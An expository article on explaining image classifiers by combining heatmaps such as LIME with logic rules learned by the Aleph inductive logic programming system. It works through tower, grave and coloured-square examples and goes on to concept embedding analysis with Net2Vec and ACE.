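# Explaining image classifiers with heatmaps and learned logic rules

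## Heatmaps, learned logic rules and why they were combined

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, healthy or diseased tissue, or tower or house. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which hold millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why a picture was assigned to a particular class. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to explain such decisions. A line of research that began around 2018, largely at the University of Bamberg in Germany, combines two forms of explanation, heatmaps and learned logic rules. A heatmap colours the regions of a picture that counted for or against the classifier's decision. A logic rule specifies which parts an object must have and how they must be arranged. The combined methods use a heatmap, or a related analysis of the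 network's inner layers, to find the parts that matter, and then use a rule-learning program to work out their arrangement.

### What the network computes and what a heatmap shows

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CNN passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of learned weights, called filters, slide across the picture. At every position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For a filter k and an input x, the output at position [a, b] is

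o[a, b] = Σ k[r, s, t] · x[a + r, b + s, t]

where r and s run over the filter's height and width, and t over its channels (in the first layer, the three colours). The sum comes out high where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. All the sums together form an activation map, a record of where the pattern occurs. Most networks then set negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the highest value in each small block. The filters of the next layer scan these maps in turn. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, describes the hierarchy that results: filters near the input respond to edges and blobs of colour, later ones to simple shapes and textures, and the last ones to whole objects. The closing layers weigh up what remains and produce a score for each class. Nobody decides what a filter should detect. During training the network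 receives labelled pictures, and an algorithm called back-propagation adjusts each weight according to its share in the error.

An attribution method takes one of these class scores and gives each pixel or region a relevance, a signed number for its contribution to that score. These numbers form a heatmap when laid over the image in colour. One such method, LIME, hides patches of the image and measures how the score changes. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of one layer and weights each by the average sensitivity of the class score to small changes in it. It then adds the weighted maps, drops the negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

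Heatmaps are useful when a network has learned the wrong thing. Rabold recounts a demonstration by the inventors of LIME, who trained a classifier on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The network learned to detect snow. A heatmap makes this error easy to see because it highlights the ground instead of the animal.

### What highlighting leaves out

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a limit of heatmaps with a photograph of a tower that has three windows one above another and a photograph of a house that has three windows side by side. If a classifier labels both correctly, the heatmap might highlight the three windows in each. A viewer can see that the tower's windows form a column, but the heatmap doesn't show whether the network used that arrangement. The network may have responded to the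 column, or only to three windows of that shape, wherever they were, and the heatmap could look the same in both cases.

Besides relations between parts, *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) lists feature values, quantities, negation and recursion as things heatmaps fail to convey. A heatmap can mark the eye in a face, but it marks tightened lids, which point to pain, the same way as wide-open eyes, which point to startle. A wheel rim may pass inspection because all the blowholes (bubbles in the cast metal) on its supporting parts are smaller than 0.5 mm, but highlighting the holes conveys neither the "all" nor the size limit. Negation is harder still, because an absent feature has no pixels to colour. If a person is not classed as a terrorist because he holds no weapon, the heatmap can colour the flower in his hand but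 not the missing weapon. Signed relevance helps only a little, since it marks regions that are in the picture and counted against the class. In recursion, a pattern repeats any number of times, and highlighting every stone in a stone circle does not show that the stones must keep growing in size, however many there are.

Finzel (2019) observed in *Learning Expressive First Order Rules* that the regions highlighted by LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation are, in logical terms, a list joined by "and". *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) works with the smallest sets of input features that are enough to derive the class of a given input. When an input has several such sets, the list can be uncertain, because a ranking of the features can match one possible line of reasoning and miss another that works equally well.

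How much this matters depends on the task. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) grant in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* that visual explanations are expressive enough when the question is whether some simple feature is present, as with the snow. Heatmaps fall short when the answer depends on position. Rabold gives the example of a broken femur, where a fracture in the middle may mean a cast and a few months' rest, while a fracture in the neck may mean an expensive prosthesis. A heatmap that marks "fracture" and "femur" is correct for both patients but doesn't distinguish between their cases.

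Like heatmaps, if-then rules can fail to express how the parts of an image are related. Some explanation methods already produce such rules. One of them, Anchors, looks for a minimal set of features that fixes the classification whatever happens to the other features. But these rules only check attributes one at a time, so they can require a window but not that one window be above another. To express that, a rule needs variables that stand for parts and relations between them.

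### How to read a rule

The rules in this research follow the notation of Prolog, a programming language built on logic. Here is one for houses:

```
house(A) :- contains(A,B), isa(B,window),
            left_of(B,C), isa(C,window).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can stand for any object. Words in lower case are constants, such as `window`, or predicates, such as `left_of`. A is therefore a house if A contains some part B, B is a window, B lies to the left of some C, and C is also a window. The part before `:-` is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. Logicians call this a Horn clause, meaning that at most one of its statements lacks a "not" when the "if" is rewritten using "or".

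A bare statement with no body and no variables, such as `left_of(w7,w8)`, is a fact. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, and this convention makes negation possible: `not armed(P)` holds when nothing in the program proves that P is armed. With negation, "all" comes within reach as well, because "all blowholes are small" means that there is no blowhole that is not small:

```
sound(R)  :- rim(R), not flawed(R).
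flawed(R) :- contains(R,H), isa(H,blowhole),
             size(H,S), S >= 0.5.
```

For recursion, a predicate appears in its own definition. These two rules describe a column of any height, counted up from a part that stands on the ground:

```
column(B) :- on_ground(B).
column(B) :- above(B,C), column(C).
```

### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP), which the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, learns rules of this kind from examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the standard task by three inputs. E⁺ is a set of positive examples, such as pictures of towers. E⁻ is a set of negative examples, such as pictures of houses. B is the background knowledge: facts about the examples, and any general rules that the user cares to add. The learner searches for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such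 that

- for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e
- for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so if everything in B and H is true, e must be true. A hypothesis that entails every positive example is complete, and one that entails no negative example is consistent. Rabold also requires that B not entail the positive examples without H, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Real data contain errors, so most systems relax the definition and look for rules that entail as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

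Most machine learning works on tables, with one row for each example and a fixed set of columns. Relations fit badly into that format. Three windows make six ordered pairs and ten make ninety, and a table would need a column for every pair under every relation. Even then, it would have no natural way to express "some window is above another". Inductive logic programming (ILP) can express this in a short rule with two variables, and it can learn from few examples, sometimes only one. Chemistry was an early success because a molecule is a set of atoms with bonds between them, and chemists could read the learned rules.

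### Aleph on a handful of buildings

Aleph, written by Ashwin Srinivasan and descended from a 1993 project at Oxford, is the ILP system behind most of the Bamberg work. Its operation is easiest to follow on a data set small enough to check by hand. Let there be two towers and two houses with three windows each:

| Picture | Class | Wall | Position of the windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | tower | brick | above(w1,w2), above(w2,w3) |
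| t2 | tower | plaster | above(w4,w5), above(w5,w6) |
| h1 | house | brick | left_of(w7,w8), left_of(w8,w9) |
| h2 | house | plaster | left_of(w10,w11), left_of(w11,w12) |

The background knowledge also includes facts such as `contains(t1,w1)`, `isa(w1,window)` and `wall(t1,brick)`, and `above` and `left_of` relations only for direct neighbours. The user adds mode declarations, which specify the predicates a rule may use and whether each argument is a variable or a constant. The target predicate is `tower`.

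Aleph begins by picking a positive example, here t1. It then builds the most specific rule that covers t1 and obeys the modes. This "bottom clause" is little more than the full description of t1 with variables in place of names:

```
tower(A) :- wall(A,brick),
            contains(A,B), contains(A,C), contains(A,D),
            isa(B,window), isa(C,window), isa(D,window),
            above(B,C), above(C,D).
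```

The rule with all nine conditions is useless on its own, because it fits t1 but not the other tower. Aleph uses it to limit the search to rules made from these nine conditions, which leaves at most 512 combinations. Nothing in t1 is left of anything else, so `left_of` is not among the conditions and Aleph never tries it.

Aleph then generalises, starting from a rule with no conditions, "everything is a tower", and trying short rules before longer ones. By default, it scores each rule as P − N, the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones.

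| Conditions in the body | Towers covered | Houses covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| wall(A,brick) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| contains(A,B) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| contains(A,B), isa(B,window) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| contains(A,B), above(B,C) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No rule can score higher than 2 with two towers in the data, so the search is over. Aleph adds the winner to its theory and removes the positive examples that it covers. Both towers go, no example remains to explain, and the program halts with a single rule:

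```
tower(A) :- contains(A,B), above(B,C).
```

If the rule had not covered a third tower, Aleph would have picked that tower as the next starting point and learned another rule for it. When Aleph finds no acceptable rule for an example, it adds the example itself to the theory as a bare fact.

The learned rule is correct on all four pictures, and yet windows have dropped out of it, as has the number three. Every part in the data is a window and every building has three, so neither helps to separate towers from houses. Now add a third house, h3, with plaster walls and three windows in a row, a gable above the middle window and a chimney above the gable. The old rule covers h3 as well, because the chimney is above something. Its score falls to 1, and under the default settings Aleph accepts no rule that covers a negative example. So the search moves on to longer rules and arrives at

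```
tower(A) :- contains(A,B), isa(B,window), above(B,C).
```

The definition of a tower is now a building with a window that has something below it. Adding one house changed the definition, even though the towers stayed the same. Rabold and colleagues point out more generally that the attributes and relations useful for explaining a class depend on the class one contrasts it with.

Every method built on Aleph inherits some of its limitations. According to the manual for SWI-Prolog's *aleph* package, the standard procedure is greedy, and its result depends on the order of the positive examples. By default, a rule can have at most four literals, which here means the head and three conditions. A rule that named all three windows and both `above` relations would need seven, so Aleph could not learn it unless the user raised the limit. Cropper and Dumančić warn that Aleph has many such parameters,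 that they can greatly influence what it learns, and that even experts find them hard to set well. They also note that Aleph struggles with recursive rules because it learns one clause at a time. Logic can express the ever-growing stones, but Aleph, the tool most often used in this research, is poorly suited to learning a rule for them.

### Explaining a network by imitation

In the toy example, whoever prepared the data supplied the labels "tower" and "house". To explain a network, one replaces these labels with the network's predictions. If the network classifies h2 as a tower, h2 becomes a positive example, even though it is a house. The learned rules form a surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the network, while the network itself still makes the decisions.

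A surrogate can be local or global. A local surrogate explains one decision, such as why the classifier labeled a particular photograph a tower, and the rule learner usually learns from altered versions of that photograph. A global surrogate describes how the classifier treats towers in general, and the rule learner learns from many different pictures.

An imitation is worth little if it is a poor one, so the standard check is fidelity, the share of pictures on which surrogate and network agree. Finzel and colleagues define it over a set of pictures D as

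fidelity = (1 / |D|) · Σ δ(m_d, r_d)

where the sum runs over all pictures d in D, m_d is the network's answer for d (1 if d belongs to the class, 0 if it does not), r_d is the rules' answer, and δ is 1 when the two are equal and 0 otherwise. If they agree on 92 pictures out of 100, fidelity is 0.92. The true labels play no part. Rules that repeat the network's mistakes score higher than rules that correct them, as they should, although matching answers do not guarantee matching reasons.

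ILP requires its rules to be complete and consistent, so a few wrong labels can spoil them. This is usually a weakness, but Finzel and colleagues argue that it is useful when the network itself produces the wrong labels. A learner that treated those labels as noise would hide the errors the user needs to see, whereas ILP's rules reflect them. The argument seems right, but it assumes that the facts about each picture are correct. If the step that detects windows misses one, the rules may look just as odd, and the user cannot tell from them where the error began.

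### From pixels to facts

ILP alone cannot replace the network because it needs facts like `contains(t1,w1)`, and a photograph doesn't come with any. Writing each pixel down as a fact would work poorly, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, has more than 50,000 of them, and a rule about the redness of one particular pixel fails when the camera moves slightly. Aleph also cannot build the concept of a window from pixels, because it only combines the predicates it is given, though some other ILP systems can invent new ones.

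Each method therefore needs a step that turns images into facts. An object detector could do part of this, but it would list what is in the picture whether or not the network used it. Rabold insists that the selected parts must be important for a decision the network has already made. A heatmap picks out the regions that mattered to that decision, and ILP finds the arrangement that separates one class from the other. The final explanation can also include both. In the illustration by Rabold and colleagues, the three windows of the house are labelled A, B and C, and the accompanying statement uses the same letters to describe which window is left of which.

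The designer must make several choices to build the facts, and these differ between methods. The parts can come from a heatmap, from an analysis of what the network's filters detect, or from a person who decides in advance which features matter. The parts then need names. A program can name plain coloured blocks by looking up the nearest colour name, but "window" requires either a detector trained on labelled pictures or a person who looks at the region and types the word. The relations have to come from a fixed list, and each needs a definition in terms of pixels, including how far a window may be from directly over another and still count as above it. The designer also has to choose the example images. Altered copies of one picture lead to a local explanation, while a sample of many pictures leads to a global one. As the house with the chimney showed, adding a single negative example can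 change the rule.

A poor choice at this stage is hard to correct later, because ILP can only use what is in the background knowledge. If `above` were removed from the facts about the first four buildings, every rule that Aleph could still form would cover at least one house. Aleph would then list t1 and t2 as towers without giving a reason, even if the network had relied on the column of windows.

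## Swapping image parts to learn a rule for one image (2018–2019)

The first rule-based explanations of image classifiers at Bamberg adapted LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier, so it does not use the network's internals. It builds a local surrogate, a weighted sum, from the classifier's scores for altered copies of an image. The Bamberg researchers kept most of this procedure but used Aleph to learn rules instead of the weighted sum.

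### How LIME scores the parts of an image

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes many altered copies of the image. For each copy, it picks at random how many patches to keep, then which ones, and paints the rest grey. A list of ones and zeros represents each copy, with a 1 for each patch kept and a 0 for each patch painted grey. LIME then gets the classifier's score for every copy.

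Next, LIME looks for a weight for each patch, such that the weights of the visible patches add up to roughly the classifier's score. Let x be the original image, z an altered copy, z′ the copy's list of ones and zeros, f(z) the classifier's score, and g(z′) = w · z′ the sum of the weights. LIME then minimises the loss

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) measures how close a copy is to the original. D is the distance between the pixel values of the two images, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. A copy with two small patches missing therefore counts for more than one with most of the picture gone. Nobody can take in hundreds of weights, so LIME also limits the explanation to K patches, which it selects with a statistical technique called Lasso before it fits the final weights.

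In one demonstration, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME, with K set to 10, highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake look fairly reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

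Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different weights for the same image. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, since copies far from the original have little influence, but later surveys of LIME list instability between runs among its known weaknesses. Results can also vary with the settings of the segmentation program, which can drastically alter the number and size of the patches.

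### What a weighted sum leaves out

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their own method. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is more responsible than any other, so a list of patches cannot explain the label. If the score is strongly non-linear even close to the original image, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

The second limit matters when parts work together. Rabold (2023), in *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming*, gives the example of a bicycle. LIME would highlight both wheels, and a viewer could not tell whether one wheel would have been enough. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 when both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. There are four possible copies (both wheels, only the left, only the right, neither), and if all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each wheel a weight of 1/3. A classifier that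 adds 1/3 to the score for every wheel it detects would get the same weights, even though it responds to a single wheel and the first classifier doesn't.

Arrangement is an even harder problem, because LIME hides patches but never moves them. In every altered copy of the tower photograph, the windows that remain visible are where they were in the original. No copy shows them side by side, so LIME cannot test how the classifier would respond to that arrangement, however many copies it generates.

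### The ancient graves

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, first tried out rules in place of the weighted sum on some invented archaeology. A program drew sparse black-and-white pictures of graves outlined by stones. Each grave was narrow or round, had many or few stones, had thick or normal corner stones, and pointed north or west. The researchers then decided, quite arbitrarily, which graves belonged to the iron age:

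```
iron(A) :- north(A), narrow(A).
iron(A) :- thick(A), narrow(A).
iron(A) :- north(A), thick(A).
```

A grave was from the Iron Age if it had at least two of three features, and otherwise it was a Viking grave. The number of stones made no difference.

The study used the handwritten rules instead of a trained network to label the graves, and it took the facts about each grave from the drawing program. It therefore tested only whether Aleph could recover known rules from a small sample of graves around the one it had to explain. It did not test whether a heatmap can find the right parts or whether a program can turn pixels into facts.

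To keep the explanation local, the researchers replaced Aleph's usual score, P − N. In the new score each covered example e has a weight that depends on d(e), its distance from the image under explanation:

score = Σ c(e) over covered positives − Σ c(e) over covered negatives, with c(e) = 1 / (1 + d(e))²

The image itself has a weight of 1, a picture at distance 1 has a weight of 1/4, and a picture at distance 3 has a weight of 1/16. Aleph works with a cost, which is this score with the sign reversed. If every distance were zero, the formula would give the old count. The distance came from a pixel-by-pixel comparison, which works badly for thin outlines because a grave shifted by a few pixels hardly overlaps with its original position. Rabold reports that shrinking the pictures first gave good enough results.

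Aleph then received one grave to explain, nine other iron age graves and ten viking graves. For a narrow, north-facing grave with thick corner stones and few stones, it returned a single rule:

```
iron(A) :- north(A).
```

This rule is not one of the handwritten ones. It gets six of the eight possible combinations of the three relevant features right. It wrongly accepts graves that face north but are neither narrow nor built with thick corner stones, and it misses narrow graves with thick corner stones that face west. Either none of the ten viking graves faced north, or those that did were too distant to count for much. For a similar grave with many stones, Aleph found this rule and a second one, "narrow and thick". Together they get seven of the eight combinations right.

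A second version of the data tested relations. Each grave now contained a row of five stones of different sizes, and it was from the iron age if three neighbouring stones grew in size from one to the next. For a run that starts at the first stone, the handwritten rule was:

```
iron(A) :- outer(A,B), next(B,C), next(C,D),
           larger(B,C), larger(C,D).
```

Here `outer` picks out the first stone, and `larger(B,C)` means that C is larger than B. The grave to be explained had stones of the sizes medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, so the last three formed the growing run. Aleph learned two rules. One was equivalent to the handwritten rule for stones two to four. The other required the fourth and fifth stones to be larger than the third, but not the fifth to be larger than the fourth. Rabold suspects that unlucky sampling caused the flaw in the second rule and notes that the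 first is exactly right. But only the flawed rule covers this grave, because the correct one requires the third stone to be larger than the second, and here they are the same size.

Aleph did leave out all four of the old attributes, which were no longer related to the class. This was encouraging as a proof of concept, but both experiments show how much a local rule depends on the few examples around it.

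### Photographs with hidden patches

Rabold moved on to a real network, Inception V3, in a master's thesis completed in October 2018 and put online five years later. Inception V3 sorts photographs into about a thousand classes. The thesis used 200 versions of a goldfish photograph, the original and 199 with random patches hidden. A version became a positive example if the network's goldfish score was at least 0.25. The facts about each version covered only the number, size and nearest colour name of its visible patches. A person could add more labels and relations through a web page.

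The score also became almost the opposite of what it had been. Versions with more of the picture hidden now counted for more, on the reasoning that if the network still recognises a goldfish, the parts left visible must be important.

With automatic facts only, Aleph produced six rules for the goldfish. Under the first, a version shows a goldfish if it contains an olive patch and a chocolate-coloured patch. The rules were right for 190 of the 200 versions (95%), but calling every version a goldfish would have been right for 186 (93%). For a school bus, Aleph produced eleven rules, several of which only listed two patches by number. These were right for 195 versions, compared with 176 for calling every version a school bus, but it is hard to see what a user would learn from them.

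Hiding patches also makes the relations that rules are supposed to add less useful. The patches never move, so `left_of(p1,p2)` is among the facts exactly when p1 and p2 are both visible. Aleph therefore cannot distinguish "p1 must be left of p2" from "p1 and p2 must both be there". Distinguishing them requires showing the classifier an image that contains both parts in a different order.

### LIME-Aleph

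This is what Rabold and colleagues did in their 2019 paper. Their method, LIME-Aleph, uses LIME only to choose the parts. It then swaps these parts in pairs. The user supplies an image, a classifier, a number of parts k, a threshold θ, and lists of the attributes and relations that a rule may mention. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run LIME and keep the k most important superpixels.
2. Describe each one. In the experiments this meant naming its mean colour.
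3. List every relation that holds between two of the selected superpixels.
4. Enter the unaltered image as the first positive example.
5. For each relation, swap the two superpixels in the image. Reverse the relation in the facts as well, and recalculate any others that the swap has changed.
6. Send the altered image to the classifier. If the score reaches θ, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
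7. Run Aleph on all the examples.

Swapping two parts of an image leaves both in the picture, so if the classifier's score then drops sharply, their presence alone cannot explain the original score.

### Green left of blue

To test the method, Rabold and colleagues generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures of coloured squares on a red background. Each square filled one cell of an 8-by-8 grid. In the first experiment, a picture belonged to the class if a green square was to the left of a blue one. They trained a small CNN with two convolutional layers of 16 filters each from scratch. They left out pooling layers because pooling discards some information about position. The network reached 93.47% accuracy on validation images.

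One of the pictures to be explained had a score of 89.83%. The researchers set θ to 0.8 and k to 3, which left room for the two squares and one patch of background. The swaps produced seven examples, three positive and four negative, and Aleph learned one rule that classified all seven correctly. With the image as the first argument of `contains`, it reads:

```
concept(A) :- contains(A,B), has_color(B,green),
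              contains(A,C), has_color(C,blue),
              left_of(B,C).
```

This is exactly the rule used to generate the pictures, and it does not include the background patch. For a second picture, Aleph found the same rule with the two variables swapped.

There was little evidence for the rule, though. Three parts form three pairs, so only three swaps are possible. If two squares are related by both `left_of` and `right_of`, the algorithm makes the same swap twice and adds the same picture to the examples twice. The seven examples therefore came from at most four different pictures, and the perfect accuracy applies only to those pictures.

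### Why the tower rules were too general

The second experiment used towers of three squares. The bottom square had to be blue, with a green and a cyan square stacked directly on it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy on this task, and its score for the tower to be explained was 94.88%. With k = 3 and θ = 0.8, LIME-Aleph generated five positive and six negative examples and learned that a picture shows a tower if it contains a cyan square that sits on some other square:

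```
concept(A) :- contains(A,B), has_color(B,cyan),
              contains(A,C), on(B,C).
```

With k = 4, which added a patch of background, the rule was different:

```
concept(A) :- contains(A,B), has_color(B,cyan),
              contains(A,C), has_color(C,blue),
              top_of(B,C).
```

The relation `on` means directly on top, while `top_of` only means somewhere above. Both rules are true of every tower, but even together they are too weak to define one. A cyan square on a blue one, with the green square in a far corner, would also satisfy both.

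For k = 3 the published numbers are enough to work out what went wrong. Two squares that touch stand in four relations (`on`, `under`, `top_of` and `bottom_of`), so the algorithm swaps them four times. The top and bottom squares don't touch, and it swaps them twice. That makes ten swaps, or eleven examples with the original. The counts fit if the original tower was blue, cyan and green from the bottom up and the network labelled every picture correctly:

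| Picture, bottom to top | Origin | Times entered | Tower? | Cyan on a square? | Cyan above blue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green | original | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| blue, green, cyan | upper two swapped | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| cyan, blue, green | lower two swapped | 4 | no | no | no |
| green, cyan, blue | top and bottom swapped | 2 | no | yes | no |

The first rule fails only on the last picture, which appears twice, so it is correct nine times out of eleven. This matches the 81.82% accuracy that Rabold and colleagues report.

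The table also shows why the rules stay so general. Every picture contains the same three squares in the same three cells, so none has a gap in the stack or lacks a colour. "Cyan above blue" separates the towers from the other pictures perfectly, and adding conditions about the green square or about squares touching would not improve the score. Even a full definition of a tower would only match the short rule on these pictures. A fourth part does allow for gaps, because a square can trade places with a piece of background, but the rule for k = 4 still did not mention them.

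It is less clear why Aleph returned the first rule at k = 3, when "cyan above blue" would have made no mistakes. Its settings must have allowed a rule to cover a few negatives, and the search may have ended too early. Rabold concludes that finding suitable settings remains an open problem.

### Choosing between rules that fit equally well

Srinivasan, who wrote Aleph, met a similar difficulty outside image classification. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) seeks to explain a type of neural network whose inputs are already statements in logic. For a molecule, one input might be whether it has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. Such inputs avoid the awkward step of turning pixels into facts, and they let the network use what chemists already know.

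Their explanations are local in the same sense as LIME's. They take one case and its near neighbours, which are cases where mostly the same statements are true, and label them all with the network's predictions. They then look for a rule that covers the neighbours with the same prediction as the original case and excludes the rest. In their example, a classifier sorts toy trains into eastbound and westbound. One train has a short car, a closed car and a long car. Its only neighbour has a short car and a closed car, and the network predicts "eastbound" for both. The explanation is the rule that a train is eastbound if it has a short car and a closed car, since both trains have these.

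A small neighbourhood rules out few explanations, so many can match the network equally well. To choose among them, Srinivasan and colleagues ask experts in advance which predicates are relevant to the problem. They treat the answers like a Bayesian prior, a preference held before seeing the data, and weigh it against how well each explanation fits the network's predictions. They found that logical rules could match the network closely within a small neighbourhood, and that the experts' information could distinguish between explanations that predicted equally well.

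In the tower experiment, a similar preference for `on` over `top_of` might have led to a definition that made more sense to experts. Such a preference is useful, but it cannot make an explanation more faithful to the network. When two rules fit all the predictions, the experts' preference determines which one is chosen, and the network may have relied on the other.

### From the rule back to the picture

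A rule with variables describes a kind of picture, but the user wants to know about a particular one, so Rabold and colleagues matched the variables to the squares that LIME had highlighted. In the first tower rule, B has to be cyan, so it must be the picture's only cyan square, and C must be the square directly below it. The combined explanation shows LIME's three highlighted squares, with a line from the cyan one to the one below it, labelled with the relation `on`. A template could turn the same rule into an English sentence. In 2019 this was still a sketch of how such an explanation might look, and the researchers had not yet tested it on people.

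### Why it did not carry over to photographs

LIME-Aleph depended on conditions that the coloured squares met but photographs usually don't. The first was a grid of square cells with known borders, which the researchers used instead of LIME's usual irregular patches. Two cells of the same size can be swapped without leaving gaps or covering anything up. An eye and an ear cut out of a photograph have different outlines, so swapping them leaves holes in one place and covers part of the image in another. Rabold acknowledges that the method therefore does not work in every domain.

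The relations must also be reversible in the image. Swapping two squares turns "left of" into "right of", but some relations cannot be reversed this way. If a pupil is inside an eye, no rearrangement of the two parts will put the eye inside the pupil and leave a meaningful picture. The experiments used colour as their only attribute, which identified each square because no two squares had the same colour. In a photograph, the mean colour of a patch is a poor guide to what the patch shows, as with the olive and chocolate patches of the goldfish.

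Even a clean swap may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. This hardly matters with coloured squares, since every swap produces another picture of the same kind. But if swapping a dog's nose with a piece of lawn lowers the score, the reason may be that the nose is no longer in its usual place, or just that the classifier responds badly to strange pictures. LIME's grey patches create the same ambiguity.

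The user also has to choose k and θ. Rabold and colleagues picked k = 3 for the first experiment because they knew there were two squares, and they advise choosing too high a number when in doubt. The threshold θ turns a continuous score into a yes or no, so at θ = 0.8 a swap that lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.79 counts the same as one that lowers it to zero. LIME's instability can also carry over to the rules, because if a second run selects a different third patch, Aleph starts from different facts. This is a minor problem with two or three bright squares on a plain background, but a larger one with a busy photograph, which has dozens of patches with similar weights.

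The researchers had hoped to explain photographs of towers and houses next, which required parts that were easy to swap. They suggested using relevance scores from the inner layers of a CNN to locate small, important regions, then having a program cut out a standard shape, such as a square or a circle, around each one.

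## Reading named concepts from inside the network (2020–2022)

LIME-Aleph could name the parts of an image only by their colour. That was enough for squares on a red background, but a rule about faces needs words like "eye" and "nose". In 2020, Rabold and colleagues looked for these parts inside the network. The later layers of a CNN often respond to parts of objects, so a layer's output may already show where the eyes are. A program could then read the eyes' position from the layer and pass it to Aleph as a fact. The technique for finding such information in a layer is called concept embedding analysis.

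Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, gives a practical reason for reading concepts from inside a network. A safety requirement for a self-driving car might be that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. Typical object detectors output only a few classes, and "eye" is not one of them, so an engineer cannot check the requirement from the outputs alone. If an inner layer distinguishes eyes from everything else, the engineer can check the requirement there.

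### A small classifier attached to a layer

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block of convolutional layers in VGG16, a widely used network, produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 filter outputs at each. The 512 numbers at one position form a vector v, which summarises what the filters have detected in that part of the image. To find out whether v carries information about a named concept c, such as "eye", one trains a small classifier on vectors from labelled images:

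E_c(v) = 1 if ⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c, and 0 otherwise

The expression ⟨v_c, v⟩ is the sum of the filters' outputs, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept vector v_c. Training sets only v_c and the threshold t_c and leaves the network unchanged. If the classifier then finds eyes in new images, the layer must contain information about eyes.

Keeping the classifier this simple helps because a larger one might learn to recognise eyes by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A linear classifier also yields one vector per concept, and these vectors can be compared. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" should be similar, and the vector for "car" should be far from both.

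Even a very accurate concept classifier shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. Later layers may not use it to compute the class score.

### How Net2Vec draws a mask

The Bamberg researchers built on the version that Fong and Vedaldi (2018) developed in *Net2Vec*. Earlier work had tried to match each concept with a single filter. Fong and Vedaldi argued that the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene.

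Net2Vec predicts a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the concept. For an image x, it computes at every position

M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

where A_k is the activation map of filter k and w_k is the filter's weight for this concept. The bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds the cut-off T_k and 0 elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi set each cut-off so high that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed it, which removes weak responses. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and a position belongs to the mask if the result is above 1/2.

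Suppose three filters have the weights 2, 1 and −1.5 for "eye". Where the first and third respond strongly, the sum is 0.5 and σ gives 0.62, so the position is in the mask. Where the second and third respond, the sum is −0.5 and σ gives 0.38, so the position is outside the mask.

The weights come from training on images in which people have marked the concept pixel by pixel. Fong and Vedaldi used BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images, with such markings for 682 of its concepts. They measured the quality of the masks by set IoU (intersection over union):

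IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here L(x) is the human marking, and both sums run over all test images that contain the concept. The score is 1 if every predicted mask matches its marking exactly and 0 if no predicted mask overlaps its marking.

On average, combinations of filters produced better masks than the best single filter, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many filters also contributed to several concepts. A method that described an image by assigning one concept to each of its most active filters would therefore often mislabel what the network had detected.

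### Concepts found by clustering

Net2Vec needs a person to choose each concept and mark examples of it, but automated concept explanations (ACE) require neither step. A program divides many images into patches, computes the network's activations for each patch, and groups patches with similar activations using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that represents each group by its centre. The centre serves as the concept vector, and a new patch belongs to the concept if its activations are close enough to that centre. The groups have no names, so a person has to look at the patches in each one and decide what they have in common.

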